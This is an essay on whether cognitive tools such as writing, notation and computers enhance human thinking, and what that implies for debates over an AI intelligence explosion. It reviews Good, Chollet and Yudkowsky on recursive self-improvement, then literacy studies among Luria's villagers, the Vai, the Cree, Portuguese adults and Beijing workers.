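# Writing, notation and computers as enhancements of human thinking

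## The dispute: do tools improve the mind or only its surroundings?

Writing, written numerals, the abacus and the computer let people solve problems they could not solve unaided. In 1991 the American cognitive scientist Donald Norman named such things cognitive artifacts. He defined them as devices that people design to keep, display or work on information, with marks or parts that stand for something else. Shopping lists, maps, multiplication tables and spreadsheets are all examples. Schooling belongs with them, though it is an institution, because most people learn to use these tools at school.

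People have written for more than five thousand years and have used existing aids to thinking to make new ones. Astronomers used written numerals to compute tables, engineers used tables and drawings to design the first electronic computers, and engineers today use computers to design processors.

This history is now used as evidence in a dispute about the future of artificial intelligence. Some writers expect that a machine able to improve its own intelligence would soon far surpass human ability, an event they call an intelligence explosion. Sceptics answer that humans have used external tools to improve their own intelligence for millennia without such an explosion. Their critics reply that the tools changed little in the brain, which does the improving. Settling the dispute depends largely on what writing or an abacus changes in the person who uses it, and what it changes only in that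 person's surroundings.

### Good's argument and Chollet's reply

The idea of an intelligence explosion goes back to I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) began by claiming that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. Later writers, including Salvaggio (2026) in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, usually quote one short passage. In it, Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion. Good added that the machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided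 that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

I. J. Good's premises don't justify his claim that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. They imply a better machine, and perhaps an endless series of them, but not how much better each would be or how long it would take to build. If each improvement were half the size of the one before, the series could continue forever without the machines ever becoming much better than the first. Writers now use the term recursive self-improvement for the general process in which a system's gains in ability make it better at producing further gains. An intelligence explosion is the special case in which this process soon raises ability far above the human level.

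François Chollet, who created the neural-network library Keras, denied that special case in his 2017 essay *The Impossibility of Intelligence Explosion*. In *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*, Crivello quotes Chollet's own summary of the argument and disputes much of it.

Chollet argues that intelligence is situational. A brain is one part of a larger system that includes a body, an environment, other people and a culture. He writes that tuning the brain alone does no more for intelligence than a faster conveyor belt does for a factory's output. He gives the example of a person of high potential born 10,000 years ago. That person would probably have grown up with a single language of fewer than 5,000 words, would never have learned to read, and would have met few intellectual challenges. Chollet concludes that people's environment holds them back more than their brains do.

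Chollet argues that most human intelligence lies outside the brain, in civilisation. A scientist who makes a breakthrough offloads large parts of the problem onto computers, colleagues, paper notes and mathematical notation, and builds on the work of thousands of predecessors. Chollet suggests that the scientist's own thinking may matter about as much to the whole process as one transistor does to a chip.

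That larger system has long improved itself, since people use the tools they have to make better ones. No single brain has ever designed an intelligence greater than its own, and if anything manages it, Chollet writes, civilisation as a whole will. A superhuman AI would then join a loop that is already turning, and would change its character no more than earlier inventions did. So far the loop has brought only roughly linear progress, because an improvement in one part runs into bottlenecks elsewhere, returns diminish and counter-reactions set in. (His critics dispute the word "linear" and point to the growth of world output.)

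The observation about tools is the strongest part of this argument. A physicist without paper, instruments or colleagues would get almost nowhere. But the example of the prehistoric genius cannot show that brains are no limit, because it changes the surroundings and keeps the brain the same. Crivello grants that the century a person is born in affects what they can do far more than their IQ does. He makes an exception for the research frontier, where many people have the same libraries and few make discoveries. His example is Albert Einstein, who worked out special relativity as a patent clerk while better-placed physicists held university posts. One famous case proves little, but it is the right kind of comparison because the tools are roughly the same and the brains differ.

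### Yudkowsky's answer

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who did much to popularise the term recursive self-improvement, answered Chollet passage by passage in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion*. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian organisation he co-founded, published the reply in December 2017. Yudkowsky argues that civilisation improves itself only if "self-improving" covers any process with a positive feedback loop. In that sense a fission bomb would also count, since neutrons split atoms that release more neutrons. Feedback loops differ enormously in speed, so the fact that people have lived safely with a slow one for thousands of years is poor evidence that a fast one is safe. Yudkowsky calls the inference from one to the other "precedented, therefore harmless".

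In his account, the machine's loop would be faster because the part that thinks would be closely connected to its tools. People read, write, type and talk slowly, and every newborn has to learn from scratch what adults already know. A machine could have a continuous, high-bandwidth connection to its onboard tools, and could copy knowledge that people have to teach. He argues that we shouldn't expect such a machine to progress slowly just because human intelligence lies mostly in civilisation.

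Yudkowsky also disputes Chollet's claim that brains were never a significant bottleneck in designing AI. He imagines AI researchers whose brains run a thousand times faster, in a simulation that gives them computers but no new experiments in physics or biology. He guesses that their research might go fifty times faster, whereas giving today's researchers processors a thousand times faster would speed it up by a factor of five at most. Even on his guesses, other parts of the process would absorb most of the thousandfold speed-up, as Chollet predicted, but the two disagree about how much of the gain would remain.

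Robin Hanson, an economist and Yudkowsky's long-standing opponent in this debate, had earlier questioned his use of the word "recursive". Hanson argued that many great innovations let people deliberately change something they had previously only inherited, and that each gave them more ways to improve everything else. He asked why Yudkowsky reserved the word for changes to the mind's architecture. Yudkowsky's reason is that a change in thinking itself affects everything that thinking produces, while a better tool helps with only some tasks.

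Evidence that tools improve minds helps Chollet's case against an intelligence explosion. If writing and numerals left human thinking as it was, history contains no example of a mind changing its own workings, so the sceptics' precedent is weak. If those inventions did change human thinking, the precedent is much stronger, because no explosion followed.

### Where a mind ends

One way to resolve the dispute is to deny that there is a firm boundary between a mind and its tools, as the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers did in *The Extended Mind* (1998). They drew on experiments with the video game Tetris, in which players fit falling shapes into gaps. Imagining a shape turned through ninety degrees takes a player about a second, while choosing and pressing a button to turn it on the screen takes about 0.3 seconds. Players often press the button just to find out whether the shape fits.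 Clark and Chalmers argued that anyone who counts the imagined turn as thinking should also count the turn on the screen as thinking. Philosophers call this rule the parity principle.

Clark and Chalmers's main example is Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who writes whatever he learns in a notebook. He wants to see an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art, looks up the address and walks to 53rd Street. Inga, whose memory is sound, recalls the address and walks there. Most people would say that Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before she recalled the address. Clark and Chalmers say the same of Otto before he opened the notebook, because the entry guides him just as her memory guides her. Their conditions are that Otto always has the notebook with him, can easily consult it, automatically trusts what he reads in it, and once accepted the entry as true. A library book that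 he opened once a year would not meet these conditions.

Frederick Adams and Kenneth Aizawa, critics of the extended mind thesis, reply that a thing can be closely connected to a thinking process without being part of it. For example, a mathematician may need a pencil, but the pencil is not part of the mathematician's thinking.

This question matters less to the dispute over an intelligence explosion than one might expect. Chollet's "We are our tools" is close to the extended mind thesis, and Salvaggio raises the same question about machines when he asks what the "self" in recursive self-improvement is. But if Clark and Chalmers are right, Otto's mind improves by definition when he buys a notebook with a better index, even though he reads no faster and is no better at solving a problem on which he has no notes. Counting tools as part of the mind changes what we call the gain, but not its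 size or consequences.

### What a tool can change

Norman had already noticed that an artifact looks different to an onlooker than to its user. To the onlooker, a person with a to-do list remembers better than the same person without one. Instead of remembering what to do, the user has to write the list, remember to look at it, and read it. The person and the list can do more together, but the person's own memory has not grown.

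Claims about writing, abacuses and computers need a finer division than mind versus surroundings. Performance with the tool is what a person can do while they have it. Retained skill is what they can still do once the tool they used is gone. General capacity covers abilities that serve many unrelated tasks, such as reasoning about new problems and working memory, which keeps a few items in mind while a person works on them.

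To multiply 347 by 268 on paper, a person multiplies 347 by 8, by 60 and by 200, writes down 2,776, 20,820 and 69,400, and adds them to get 92,996. She performs very well with this tool, though she never needs much more in her head than a product of two single digits and a digit to carry. The rest is on the paper, where the columns keep the tens and hundreds apart.

Without paper, she still knows her multiplication tables and the order of the steps, and she may well manage 47 times 8. With 347 times 268, she has to remember 2,776 while she works out 20,820, and most people forget one or the other. What she can still do without paper is her retained skill. It may be greater than if she had never learned the written method, and it may also be less than if she had spent all those years practising mental arithmetic.

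Suppose she is then given a kind of puzzle she has never seen. Chollet designed a set of these, called ARC, as a sort of IQ test for machines, and he describes them in a 2024 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (*Francois Chollet — Why the biggest AI models can't solve simple puzzles*). Each puzzle shows a few pairs of small grids, in which some unstated rule turns one grid into the other. The solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The rules draw only on basic notions such as counting, symmetry and what makes an object. If years of long multiplication had made her better at these puzzles, the gain would be in general capacity. Psychologists use the term "transfer" for improvement on tasks a person has not practised.

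One of these effects can rise while another falls, so a researcher who tests people only while they use the tool learns nothing about the other two. To measure those, she has to take the tool away, set a task that nobody has practised, and compare the users with similar people who never had the tool.

Chollet has since relied on a similar distinction. In 2017 he wrote that there is no such thing as general intelligence. He later told Patel that people do have it, and defined it as the ability to approach any problem and master it quickly from very little data. He argued that accumulating skills makes a system more useful but not more intelligent. The two statements are compatible if in 2017 he was denying only that any mind could do well at every conceivable problem. But under the later definition, a civilisation that accumulates tools and methods may be gaining skill without gaining intelligence,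 which is close to Yudkowsky's earlier objection. Chollet could answer that science also lets people master new problems faster, and that this would count as intelligence at the level of the whole civilisation.

He is still interested in self-improving machines. The technology news site The Decoder reports that his laboratory, Ndea, aims to build AI that improves itself through experience. According to Summify's *François Chollet*, he expects artificial general intelligence by about 2030 and hopes to take people out of the improvement loop, though this is a machine-made summary of a podcast and so weak evidence of his exact words. This is consistent with the essay, in which he rejected the idea of an intelligence explosion but not that of a self-improvement loop.

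### The feedback factor

Whether a loop runs away depends on its feedback factor, k, which is the further improvement that each unit of improvement produces. The letter comes from reactor physics, where k is the number of neutrons in one generation divided by the number in the previous generation.

Yudkowsky illustrates a low k with an optimising compiler, a program that translates the code people write into instructions a machine can run and makes the resulting program faster. A compiler is itself a program, so a programmer can run it on itself. Ordinarily only the first run brings a speedup, because the faster compiler finds the same improvements as the slower one. Yudkowsky therefore supposes a compiler with more possible optimisations than it has time to search. Run on itself, it becomes 20% faster, so it can search 20% more in the same time. If gains are proportional to searching (he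 admits that this is unrealistic), the next version is 1.2 × 20%, or 24%, faster than the original. The version after that is 1.24 × 20%, or 24.8%, faster. Each round adds a fifth of what the previous round added, so k is 0.2 and the total speedup approaches 25%.

If k is below 1, a first gain g grows to a total of g + gk + gk² + … = g/(1 − k). With a first gain of 20%, the total gain is 40% if k is 0.5 and 200% if k is 0.9. If k is exactly 1, every round adds another 20 points. If k is above 1, each round adds more than the last until something outside the loop stops the growth.

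The factor k applies per round, not per year, so a loop with k above 1 would still seem slow to the people living through it if each round took a century. People also keep adding new improvements. If they do so at a steady rate u and k is below 1, the total eventually rises linearly at the rate u/(1 − k). Linear progress, if that is what the record shows, is therefore compatible with real but weak feedback.

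Only gains that help produce further gains count towards k. A notation that helps mathematicians devise better notation counts, but typing letters faster does not. Better performance with a tool can lead to further gains as long as the tool remains available, as paper does for mathematicians, and this is where Chollet's position is strongest. An increase in general capacity would have a wider effect, because it would help with every later improvement, including those that no existing tool helps with.

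Access to one's own workings does not guarantee a large k, however. The computer scientist Douglas Lenat's program Eurisko used rules of thumb for tasks such as designing fleets for the war game Traveller. It also had rules for inventing and revising rules, which it could apply to themselves. It became Traveller champion without having played a human before. Yet its self-revisions led to too few further revisions, and its progress stalled even though Lenat helped by pruning its rules. Yudkowsky, who tells the story, considers Eurisko's loop more closed than any before it. An explosive mind must therefore differ from a person with tools in more than its power to rewrite itself. Yudkowsky thinks Eurisko lacked insight, the abstract knowledge that lets people skip most of the bad options.

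Chollet (2012) had earlier offered a reason why any such loop would weaken. *The Singularity is not coming* models a scientific field as 100 possible discoveries, each with a random impact and requiring a random amount of effort. Researchers arrive one after another, each with the same total effort available, and take whatever remaining discoveries give them the most impact. Over 100 runs, the first researcher collected 801 points of impact on average, the second 310 and the third 246. Chollet then imagined an AI that does research on AI and works faster with each discovery. The impact of successive discoveries shrinks by a constant factor, so the AI's accumulated knowledge approaches a ceiling, its speed levels off, and progress dwindles unless someone supplies exponentially growing computing power.

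Chollet largely built this conclusion into his assumptions. He assumed a finite stock of discoveries, which must run out, but he had no data on its size. He acknowledged that progress could be exponential at first if the stock were large. His averages also do not fall by a constant factor, since the second is 39% of the first and the third is 79% of the second. He invited readers to treat the model as something from "a random blog".

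Attempts to measure the loop in today's AI are recent and rough. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, a guest essay from September 2026, Naam estimates that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, which seems to put k between 0.1 and 0.2. He adds that he could be wrong and that the field needs better data. Salvaggio cites an estimate by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, that Anthropic's benchmark scores rose as much in one year as they would previously have risen in two, and that AI help with code accounted for 80% of the acceleration. METR attached substantial uncertainty to the figure, and Anthropic redacted the evidence that METR had found most useful. Even an exact figure would not show whether k is above or below 1, because a doubled pace is consistent with either. That depends on whether the faster pace leads to another increase in pace.

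## Writing and reasoning: the literacy thesis and its test among the Vai

Several scholars have claimed that writing changed how people reason, even when they have no text in front of them. If they are right, an invention has already raised people's general mental capacity, which is the precedent that sceptics of an intelligence explosion need. In Plato's *Phaedrus*, by contrast, Socrates warns that people who rely on writing will stop using their memories and will only seem wise.

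### Why writing might change reasoning

Most later work on writing and reasoning starts from *The Consequences of Literacy* (Goody and Watt, 1963), an essay by Jack Goody, a British anthropologist who had done fieldwork in northern Ghana, and the literary scholar Ian Watt. It begins with how people without writing remember the past. The Tiv of Nigeria recited genealogies some twelve generations deep and used them in court to settle what one man owed another. Early British administrators wrote these genealogies down. Forty years later their successors were still consulting the written lists, and the Tiv insisted that the lists were wrong. Goody and Watt argued that families had grown, split and moved in the meantime, and the Tiv had gradually adjusted the genealogies to match. Nobody had noticed, because nobody could compare the current genealogies with those recited decades earlier. Similarly,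 the Gonja of northern Ghana used to say that the founder of their state had seven sons, one for each division whose chief could become ruler. Sixty years later, after two of the divisions had disappeared, they said he had five.

A written statement stays the same while people's views change, so a reader can compare it with a newer one and see that they conflict. According to a summary by the psychologist David Olson, Goody and Watt credited alphabetic writing with sharply separating myth from history and with new kinds of thinking based on awareness of language and on formal logic. They located the change in Athens in the sixth and fifth centuries BC and thought the alphabet mattered because ordinary people could learn it. They contrasted it with Chinese writing. In the version of their essay in Goody's (1968) *Literacy in Traditional Societies*, they said that reasonable literacy in Chinese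 required at least 3,000 characters, so only a small, specially trained group could master it. They also listed other causes of the Greek change, including an economic revival, a decentralised society and contact with the East.

Goody worked out the mechanism further in a 1977 book, *The Domestication of the Savage Mind*. Speech fades as soon as someone utters it. Writing holds the words still and separates them from the speaker, so that a reader can check an argument for contradictions, reorder a list, or notice an empty cell in a table. Levinson (2020), in *On ‘Technologies of the Intellect’*, a lecture in Goody's honour, quotes Goody as denying that list-making merely adds a skill and calling it a change in "capacity". Goody thought that the alphabet gave people new mental programs, and he left open whether it also changed the hardware, by which he meant the nervous system. (Neuroscientists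 have since found changes in the brains of people who learn to read.)

The classicist Eric Havelock instead attributed the change mainly to the alphabet. *Rethinking the Goody Myth* (Cole and Cole, 2006) quotes his comparison of the alphabet with atomism, the Greek theory that matter consists of particles too small to see. Havelock thought both required people to turn what they perceived into abstract mental units. The literary scholar Walter Ong attributed the change to the way writing, and above all print, lays words out in space. He associated speech with circular patterns of reasoning and literacy with linear ones, and he argued that print helped people think of themselves as individuals distinct from their community.

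Olson argued that literate people come to find meaning in the text, while listeners look to the speaker and the situation. Literate people, he thought, can therefore work out what follows from a sentence whether or not it is true. He also thought this ability took years of schooling and that people in cultures without writing did not develop it.

Goody, Havelock and Ong drew mostly on the history of texts and of the societies that produced them. Scribner and Cole (1978), in *Unpackaging literacy*, objected that such evidence is a weak basis for conclusions about individual minds. Greek treatises on logic show what a few Greeks did with writing, but not whether learning to read and write made ordinary Greeks reason better. Finding that out requires testing people who can read and similar people who cannot.

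### Luria's villagers

The Soviet psychologist Alexander Luria made the first large attempt to test whether literacy changes how people reason. Glozman, in *A reproduction of Luria's expedition to central Asia*, dates the work to 1931–1933, but Luria's book about it did not come out until 1974. He planned it with Lev Vygotsky, who held that people develop their higher mental abilities by adopting their culture's tools, including writing. They chose Uzbekistan and Kirghizia, where the government was collectivising farms and opening schools in villages whose peasants had never learned to read.

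In *Cultural Differences in Thinking*, Luria describes how the team compared five groups. Two groups, women in remote villages and peasants who still farmed for themselves, had no schooling and could not read. The other three were women on short courses for kindergarten teachers, active collective-farm workers, and women who had entered a teachers' school after two or three years of study. The experimenters talked with people at length in tea houses and around campfires, and introduced the problems gradually, as if they were riddles.

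One problem stated that all bears in the far north, where there is snow, are white, and that Novaya Zemlya is in the far north. The experimenter then asked what colour the bears there were. A 37-year-old villager answered that there were different sorts of bears. When the experimenter repeated the problem, the man said he had seen a black bear and no others. Pressed again, he said, "We always speak only of what we see." He added that he would believe a man of sixty or eighty who had seen a white bear and told people about it, but he had not seen one and so could not say. A young Uzbek who was listening then volunteered that, going by the experimenter's words, the bears were white. The more educated participants gave that answer at once.

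Sorting tasks produced a similar contrast. Rakmat, a thirty-year-old illiterate peasant, looked at drawings of a hammer, a saw, a log and a hatchet and said that they all belonged together, because without the log the tools would have nothing to work on. The experimenter pointed out that three of them were tools. Rakmat agreed but said that people with tools still need wood. Participants with only a year or two of schooling usually grouped such objects by category.

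Luria concluded that the illiterate villagers reasoned very well about matters they knew but had not acquired the syllogism as a way of drawing conclusions about anything else. The villager's refusal can also be read as a valid deduction. *Does The Hedgehog Climb Trees?* (Dolinina, 1998) reports a reply by a researcher named Moore, who spelled out the reasoning behind such refusals: if I could tell, I would have seen it; I have not seen it, so I cannot tell. This deduction starts from a rule about when a person is entitled to speak, and it differs from the expected answer only in its premises. The same article discusses a syllogism that Sylvia Scribner used in her research: everyone who owns a house pays house tax, and a man named Boima pays none, so does he own a house? Someone reasoning from experience may well answer that he does but has no money for the tax.

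Some researchers therefore treat the syllogism as a genre, like the riddle or the folktale, with the unusual rule that nobody may question the premises. People learn this rule at school. *The Cognitive Consequences of Education*, a study by Cole, Sharp and Lave of adults and children in Yucatán, Mexico, found that a few years of schooling seemed to be enough for people to accept syllogisms as puzzles to solve using only the premises given. A few years is plenty of time to learn the rules of a genre, but seems short for changing how a person thinks.

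Even if Luria had found a deep change in reasoning, he could not have said that writing caused it. The people who could read had also attended courses or schools, and many of them planned production on collective farms, divided up the labour and took part in meetings. Some had changed their way of life a great deal and were still barely literate. Luria gave most weight to the reorganisation of people's activities, and especially to schooling. The American psychologist Patricia Greenfield had the same difficulty in Senegal in the 1960s. She found that Wolof children who went to school sorted pictures more flexibly than those who did not, and explained their reasons more fully, but the schoolchildren had both learned to read and spent years answering a teacher's questions. To separate the effects of literacy and schooling, researchers needed people who could read but had never been to school.

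### A script learned at home

Scribner and Michael Cole, then at Rockefeller University, found such people among the Vai, who live on the north-west coast of Liberia. Roughly 150 years earlier, the Vai had invented a script for their language that uses one character per syllable. They passed it on without schools or professional teachers. Scribner and Cole (1978) estimated in *Literacy without Schooling* that 20 to 25 percent of Vai men could read and write it. Learning the script did not require anyone to master knowledge that other villagers lacked, and in most other ways the Vai closely resembled neighbouring peoples.

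Cole and Cole explain that many Vai learned Arabic in Quranic schools, where most learned to recite the text without understanding the language, and that others learned English in mission or government schools that followed a European model. Scribner and Cole could therefore compare people who had learned the Vai script, been to school, done both, or done neither. They also asked about travel, wage labour and knowledge of other languages, since any of these might affect test results.

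They gave questionnaires and tests to more than 700 adults. In one test, people had to learn a list of items from several familiar categories, which is easier for anyone who notices the categories. In others, they were given problems like the one about the bears, or had to sort geometric figures that could be grouped by size, shape or number. The researchers then used regression, a statistical method that estimates what each factor contributes while holding the others constant.

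Schooling was associated with better performance, as in earlier studies, but literacy in the Vai script was not. Scribner and Cole reported that literate Vai did not differ significantly from those who could not read on any of these tasks, including the sorting and reasoning tasks that Greenfield's and Olson's work had singled out as sensitive to writing. Cole and Cole's later account, which draws on the full 1981 book, records one exception: literate people were better at sorting the figures by more than one criterion. They were not better at the syllogisms or at remembering the list.

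The tests could detect a difference, because they detected one for schooling. Differences in who learned the script do not easily explain the result either. Nobody assigned Vai men at random to learn it, so the brighter and more curious were probably more likely to take it up. That would have made literate men do better on general tests even if the script had done nothing for them, but they did not.

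Scribner and Cole next tested a narrower idea, also supported by Goody, that learning to write teaches people to analyse language itself. Their tasks required people to distinguish a thing from its name, say what was wrong with an ungrammatical sentence, define words, and reason from the evidence in a syllogism. Literate Vai did slightly better on some of these, such as explaining grammatical errors in spoken Vai. But people who did well on one task were hardly more likely than others to do well on the rest, which suggests that the tasks did not all draw on a single awareness of language.

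### Letters, a board game and slow speech

After a year of fieldwork, Scribner and Cole's laboratory tasks had produced little, and they turned to studying how the Vai used their script. Literate men wrote and received between one and forty letters a month, many of which arrived by taxi. They kept lists of who had given what at funerals, because the family had to return each gift. Some kept business ledgers, and a few wrote family histories. One Muslim association governed itself by a constitution written in the script.

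The researchers started with letters. A man writing to a relative in another town has to make everything clear on the page, since the reader cannot interrupt him. Letter-writers had developed conventions for this, such as announcing the subject before going into detail. In a letter from 1964, a man says he is about to ask for a favour, then explains that he still owes $40 to the people who sawed his timber.

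To find out whether this experience helped when people were not writing, the researchers taught people a simple game with very little verbal explanation. Two players race counters along a board of eight coloured stripes, drawing coloured chips to decide their moves. Each person then explained the game, with the board out of sight, to someone who did not know it, and also dictated a letter about it to someone far away. In both the explanation and the letter, the literate men gave much more information about the game and its materials than the men who could not write. They almost always began by saying what kind of game it was, as they would in a letter. They did so even face to face, with no script to rely on, so they had retained the skill and transferred it from writing to talking.

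The second experiment concerned reading. The Vai script is hard to decipher because it does not mark tone, marks vowel length inconsistently and leaves no spaces between words. Readers say strings of syllables aloud repeatedly, varying tone and vowel length, until they recognise words. Scribner and Cole guessed that this practice would help them understand broken-up speech. They played recordings of a native speaker reading Vai sentences slowly, with pauses either between words or between syllables, and asked listeners to repeat each sentence and answer a question about it. Readers of the script had no advantage when the pauses fell between words, but when the pauses fell between syllables, advanced readers did better than everyone else, including people with fewer years of practice.

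Cole and Cole report that literate Vai were also better at reading and writing rebuses, in which pictures stand for sounds. They add that Western schooling, which had helped so much on the general tests, did not help people split text into syllables or do a memory task that the researchers had modelled on the way Quranic pupils learn to recite.

These effects were real and useful, but limited to tasks similar to the activity that had produced them. On every task, some people who could not read scored as high as those who could. Scribner and Cole called literacy a practice, like playing the piano or sewing trousers, in which people get better at the particular things they do. They connected this view with the psychologists Edward Thorndike and Robert Woodworth's proposal, from the beginning of the twentieth century, that training carries over from one task to another only as far as the two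 share elements.

The Cree of northern Canada also use a syllabic script independently of school. In *Syllabic Literacy and Cognitive Performance Among the Cree*, Berry and Bennett (1989) found that about two-thirds of the people in four Cree communities could read it, a far larger share than among the Vai. They gave a smaller group tests of general, spatial and language ability and of reading, and found that schooling mattered clearly more than knowledge of the script. Schooling had more influence on general ability and English than on spatial ability, and people with more schooling were worse at reading the syllabic script. Scribner and Cole's result therefore does not seem to be peculiar to the Vai.

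### How much the Vai result can refute

A defender of the literacy thesis can reply that neither people provides a fair test of it. The Vai mostly wrote letters and lists, and very few of them wrote arguments, compared texts or criticised a predecessor's book. If writing improves reasoning by letting people inspect an argument, people who seldom write arguments down will gain little from it.

Scribner and Cole largely accepted this. They expected that critically analysing texts would promote analytic skills and that memorising the same texts would not, so they allowed that Olson's predictions might hold where people use writing in the way he had in mind. But this defence weakens the literacy thesis, because it attributes the gain to arguing and analysing, and writing is one setting in which people do that. Disputes and law courts also give people practice in argument, and Goody himself had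 found sceptics and critical thinkers in Ghanaian societies without writing.

Havelock could also object that the Vai script is not an alphabet. This would defend his version of the thesis and the part of Goody and Watt's that depends on alphabets being easy to learn, but not the view that writing speech down is enough. Kathleen Gough had already challenged the emphasis on the alphabet before the Vai study. In the collection that Goody edited in 1968, she used evidence from India and China to show that non-alphabetic scripts could become very widespread, and she disputed the claim that literacy everywhere leads people to question authority. Goody welcomed the correction and agreed that literacy was a necessary but not sufficient cause of such changes.

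Tests of individuals also miss any effect that reaches the whole society. As Scribner and Cole themselves pointed out, people may first develop a way of reasoning with the help of texts and later pass it on by word of mouth, for example in a teacher's questions to a pupil. If literate and non-literate villagers both picked up the habit, a comparison between them would show no difference, even though writing had changed how everyone there reasoned. The Vai, most of whom are Muslims, had lived for a long time under the influence of a religion with a written scripture. Nobody knows whether this affected their reasoning, but a comparison between neighbours could not have shown it.

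### Goody's reply

Goody had visited Scribner and Cole during the Vai project and worked with them on one villager's papers, which included a family almanac and business records. Cole and Cole summarise his reply to the research, which appeared in his 1987 book *The Interface between the Written and the Oral*. He objected to the researchers' reliance on psychological experiments, which he thought could detect only the short-term effects of literacy on an individual. He called these effects unmediated. He was interested in mediated effects, which built up over generations as people invented lists, tables and dictionaries and taught one another to use them.

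Michael Cole, who had run the Vai study with Scribner, and the anthropologist Jennifer Cole thought this was a poor distinction. Goody had taken the word "mediated" from Vygotsky's school of psychology, which holds that culture shapes all human thinking, including whatever a person does in a psychologist's test. He had also accepted Vygotsky's claims about the effects of writing, although Vygotsky lived in a country where children learned to write at school and had never separated the effects of writing from those of schooling. Still, Cole and Cole defended Goody against critics who read him as saying that literacy transforms any society it enters. He had repeatedly denied this, though some of his examples and phrases invited that reading. Other critics thought that his qualifications had destroyed the thesis and that he could not keep both.

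Levinson reports that Goody divided the effects of literacy into three: storing knowledge across generations, communicating within one, and changing what goes on inside the head. The first, a cultural effect, can be very large even if the third, an individual one, is small. In 1705 Edmond Halley predicted that a comet would return about every 75 years, using records that astronomers had kept for hundreds of years. No observer could have lived long enough to see the pattern alone. Halley did not need a better brain than earlier astronomers, or any general capacity gained from learning to read.

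The Vai and Cree results count against the idea that writing alone improves individual thinking in general. They don't bear on the growth of a society's stored knowledge, which is the kind of improvement Chollet had in mind when he said that most of human intelligence lies in civilisation. Stored knowledge can help people produce more of it, as when Halley's prediction became a record that later astronomers could use.

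## What learning to read changes in the brain and in hearing speech

Goody left open whether the alphabet changed the brain's hardware as well as its programs. Psychologists and neuroscientists have since studied this question in adults who never learned to read or who learned late. Most of their tests measure abilities simpler than reasoning, such as noticing that the spoken word "cat" begins with a separate sound.

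### Taking a sound off a word

Anyone who can spell "cat" knows that the spoken word has three sounds. This is not obvious from listening alone, because neighbouring sounds overlap in speech and listeners attend to the meaning. In an American study from 1974, 17% of kindergarten children and 70% of first-graders could tap out the number of sounds in a word. The first-graders were a year older and had started learning to read, and either could explain the difference.

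Morais, Cary and colleagues (1979) separated the two explanations in *Does awareness of speech as a sequence of phones arise spontaneously?* by testing adults who had grown up without learning to read. The study took place in a poor farming area of Portugal, where many people from peasant families had taken jobs in the textile industry. Thirty participants could not read. Another thirty, from the same background, had learned at fifteen or later in classes run by the government, the army or an employer.

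Each person had to add a sound to the beginning of a word or remove its first sound. For example, removing the first sound of the made-up word "purso" gives "urso", Portuguese for "bear". They did fifteen practice items with corrections, then twenty test items without corrections. In half of the test items, both the starting word and the answer were made up, as when "osa" becomes "posa". These items matter most because nobody can solve them by searching their memory for a real word that sounds similar.

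The illiterate group answered 19% of the made-up words correctly and the late readers 72%. Half of the illiterate people got every one wrong, but none of the late readers did. The illiterate group's scores were slightly below those of Belgian six-year-olds in their third month of school. People who learned to read after the age of 25 did about as well as those who learned earlier.

To check whether the illiterate participants might simply have misunderstood the task, two of the researchers could draw on an earlier test of twelve other illiterate people from the same area, who had to reverse the order of two syllables or two single sounds. They got 48% of the syllable reversals right but only 9% of the sound reversals, so they could follow this kind of instruction when the pieces were syllables.

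The two groups may also have differed from the start, which is harder to rule out. Some people may never have learned to read because they found it difficult to pick sounds apart. Among those who learned to read late, people who had earned a course certificate scored 79% and the rest scored 55%. We would expect this gap if the ability to pick sounds apart helps people learn to read, but also if good teaching produces that ability.

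### The same test in Beijing

Researchers could avoid this problem in China. Since 1958, Chinese primary schools have taught pinyin, a spelling of Chinese in Roman letters, for about four weeks before children start on the characters. Adults hardly use it, so people who finished primary school before 1958 could read well without knowing an alphabet. Whether someone had learned one depended mostly on age rather than talent or effort.

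In *The ability to manipulate speech sounds depends on knowing alphabetic writing* (1986), Read, Zhang and colleagues adapted the Portuguese test to Chinese syllables and gave it to cooks, gardeners, tailors and other workers at a Beijing university. The eighteen who knew only characters got 21% of the made-up words right, and the twelve who had also learned pinyin got 83%. The two groups' scores barely overlapped.

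The groups were not perfectly matched, since those who knew only characters were on average sixteen years older and had three fewer years of schooling. But they had still attended school for seven years and been reading for about four decades, and they scored almost the same as Portuguese villagers who had mostly never been to school. A comparison across two languages is rough, but it suggests that neither schooling nor reading characters had improved this skill much. Read and his colleagues concluded that it comes from alphabetic literacy, not from literacy in general.

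People usually acquire the skill by learning an alphabet, though there may be other ways. Thirteen of the character readers retook the test with a different sound. Most did no better, but one went from getting one made-up word right to getting all ten right.

Three people in the pinyin group could no longer read pinyin fluently. One, a cook, could read only five of ten simple words, yet she answered 14 of 20 test items correctly. The other two each answered 17 correctly. The skill they had gained from learning pinyin had outlasted much of their ability to read it. Three people is a small sample, but the whole group had learned pinyin an average of 27 years earlier and could still do the task.

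The two experiments together support Havelock's idea that an alphabet makes people think in abstract units, but only for the sounds of speech. *How Literacy Acquisition Affects the Illiterate Mind* (Huettig and Mishra, 2014), a review of research on illiterate adults, found no experimental evidence that alphabets give their users a wider intellectual advantage.

Illiterate people can also tell speech sounds apart. In an experiment described by Huettig and Mishra, artificial syllables changed in small steps from "ba" to "da", and both illiterate and literate listeners heard two distinct syllables instead of a gradual change. The boundary was less sharp for the illiterate listeners, who were also more likely to hear "da", a real word in Portuguese. Both groups also experienced the McGurk illusion, in which a person who hears "ba" while watching someone say "ga" reports "da". Huettig and Mishra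 called the conclusion tentative because they knew of only these two studies of basic speech perception in illiterate adults. The evidence so far suggests that learning an alphabet greatly improves people's ability to work with speech sounds deliberately but has little effect on how they tell them apart.

### Reusing the visual cortex

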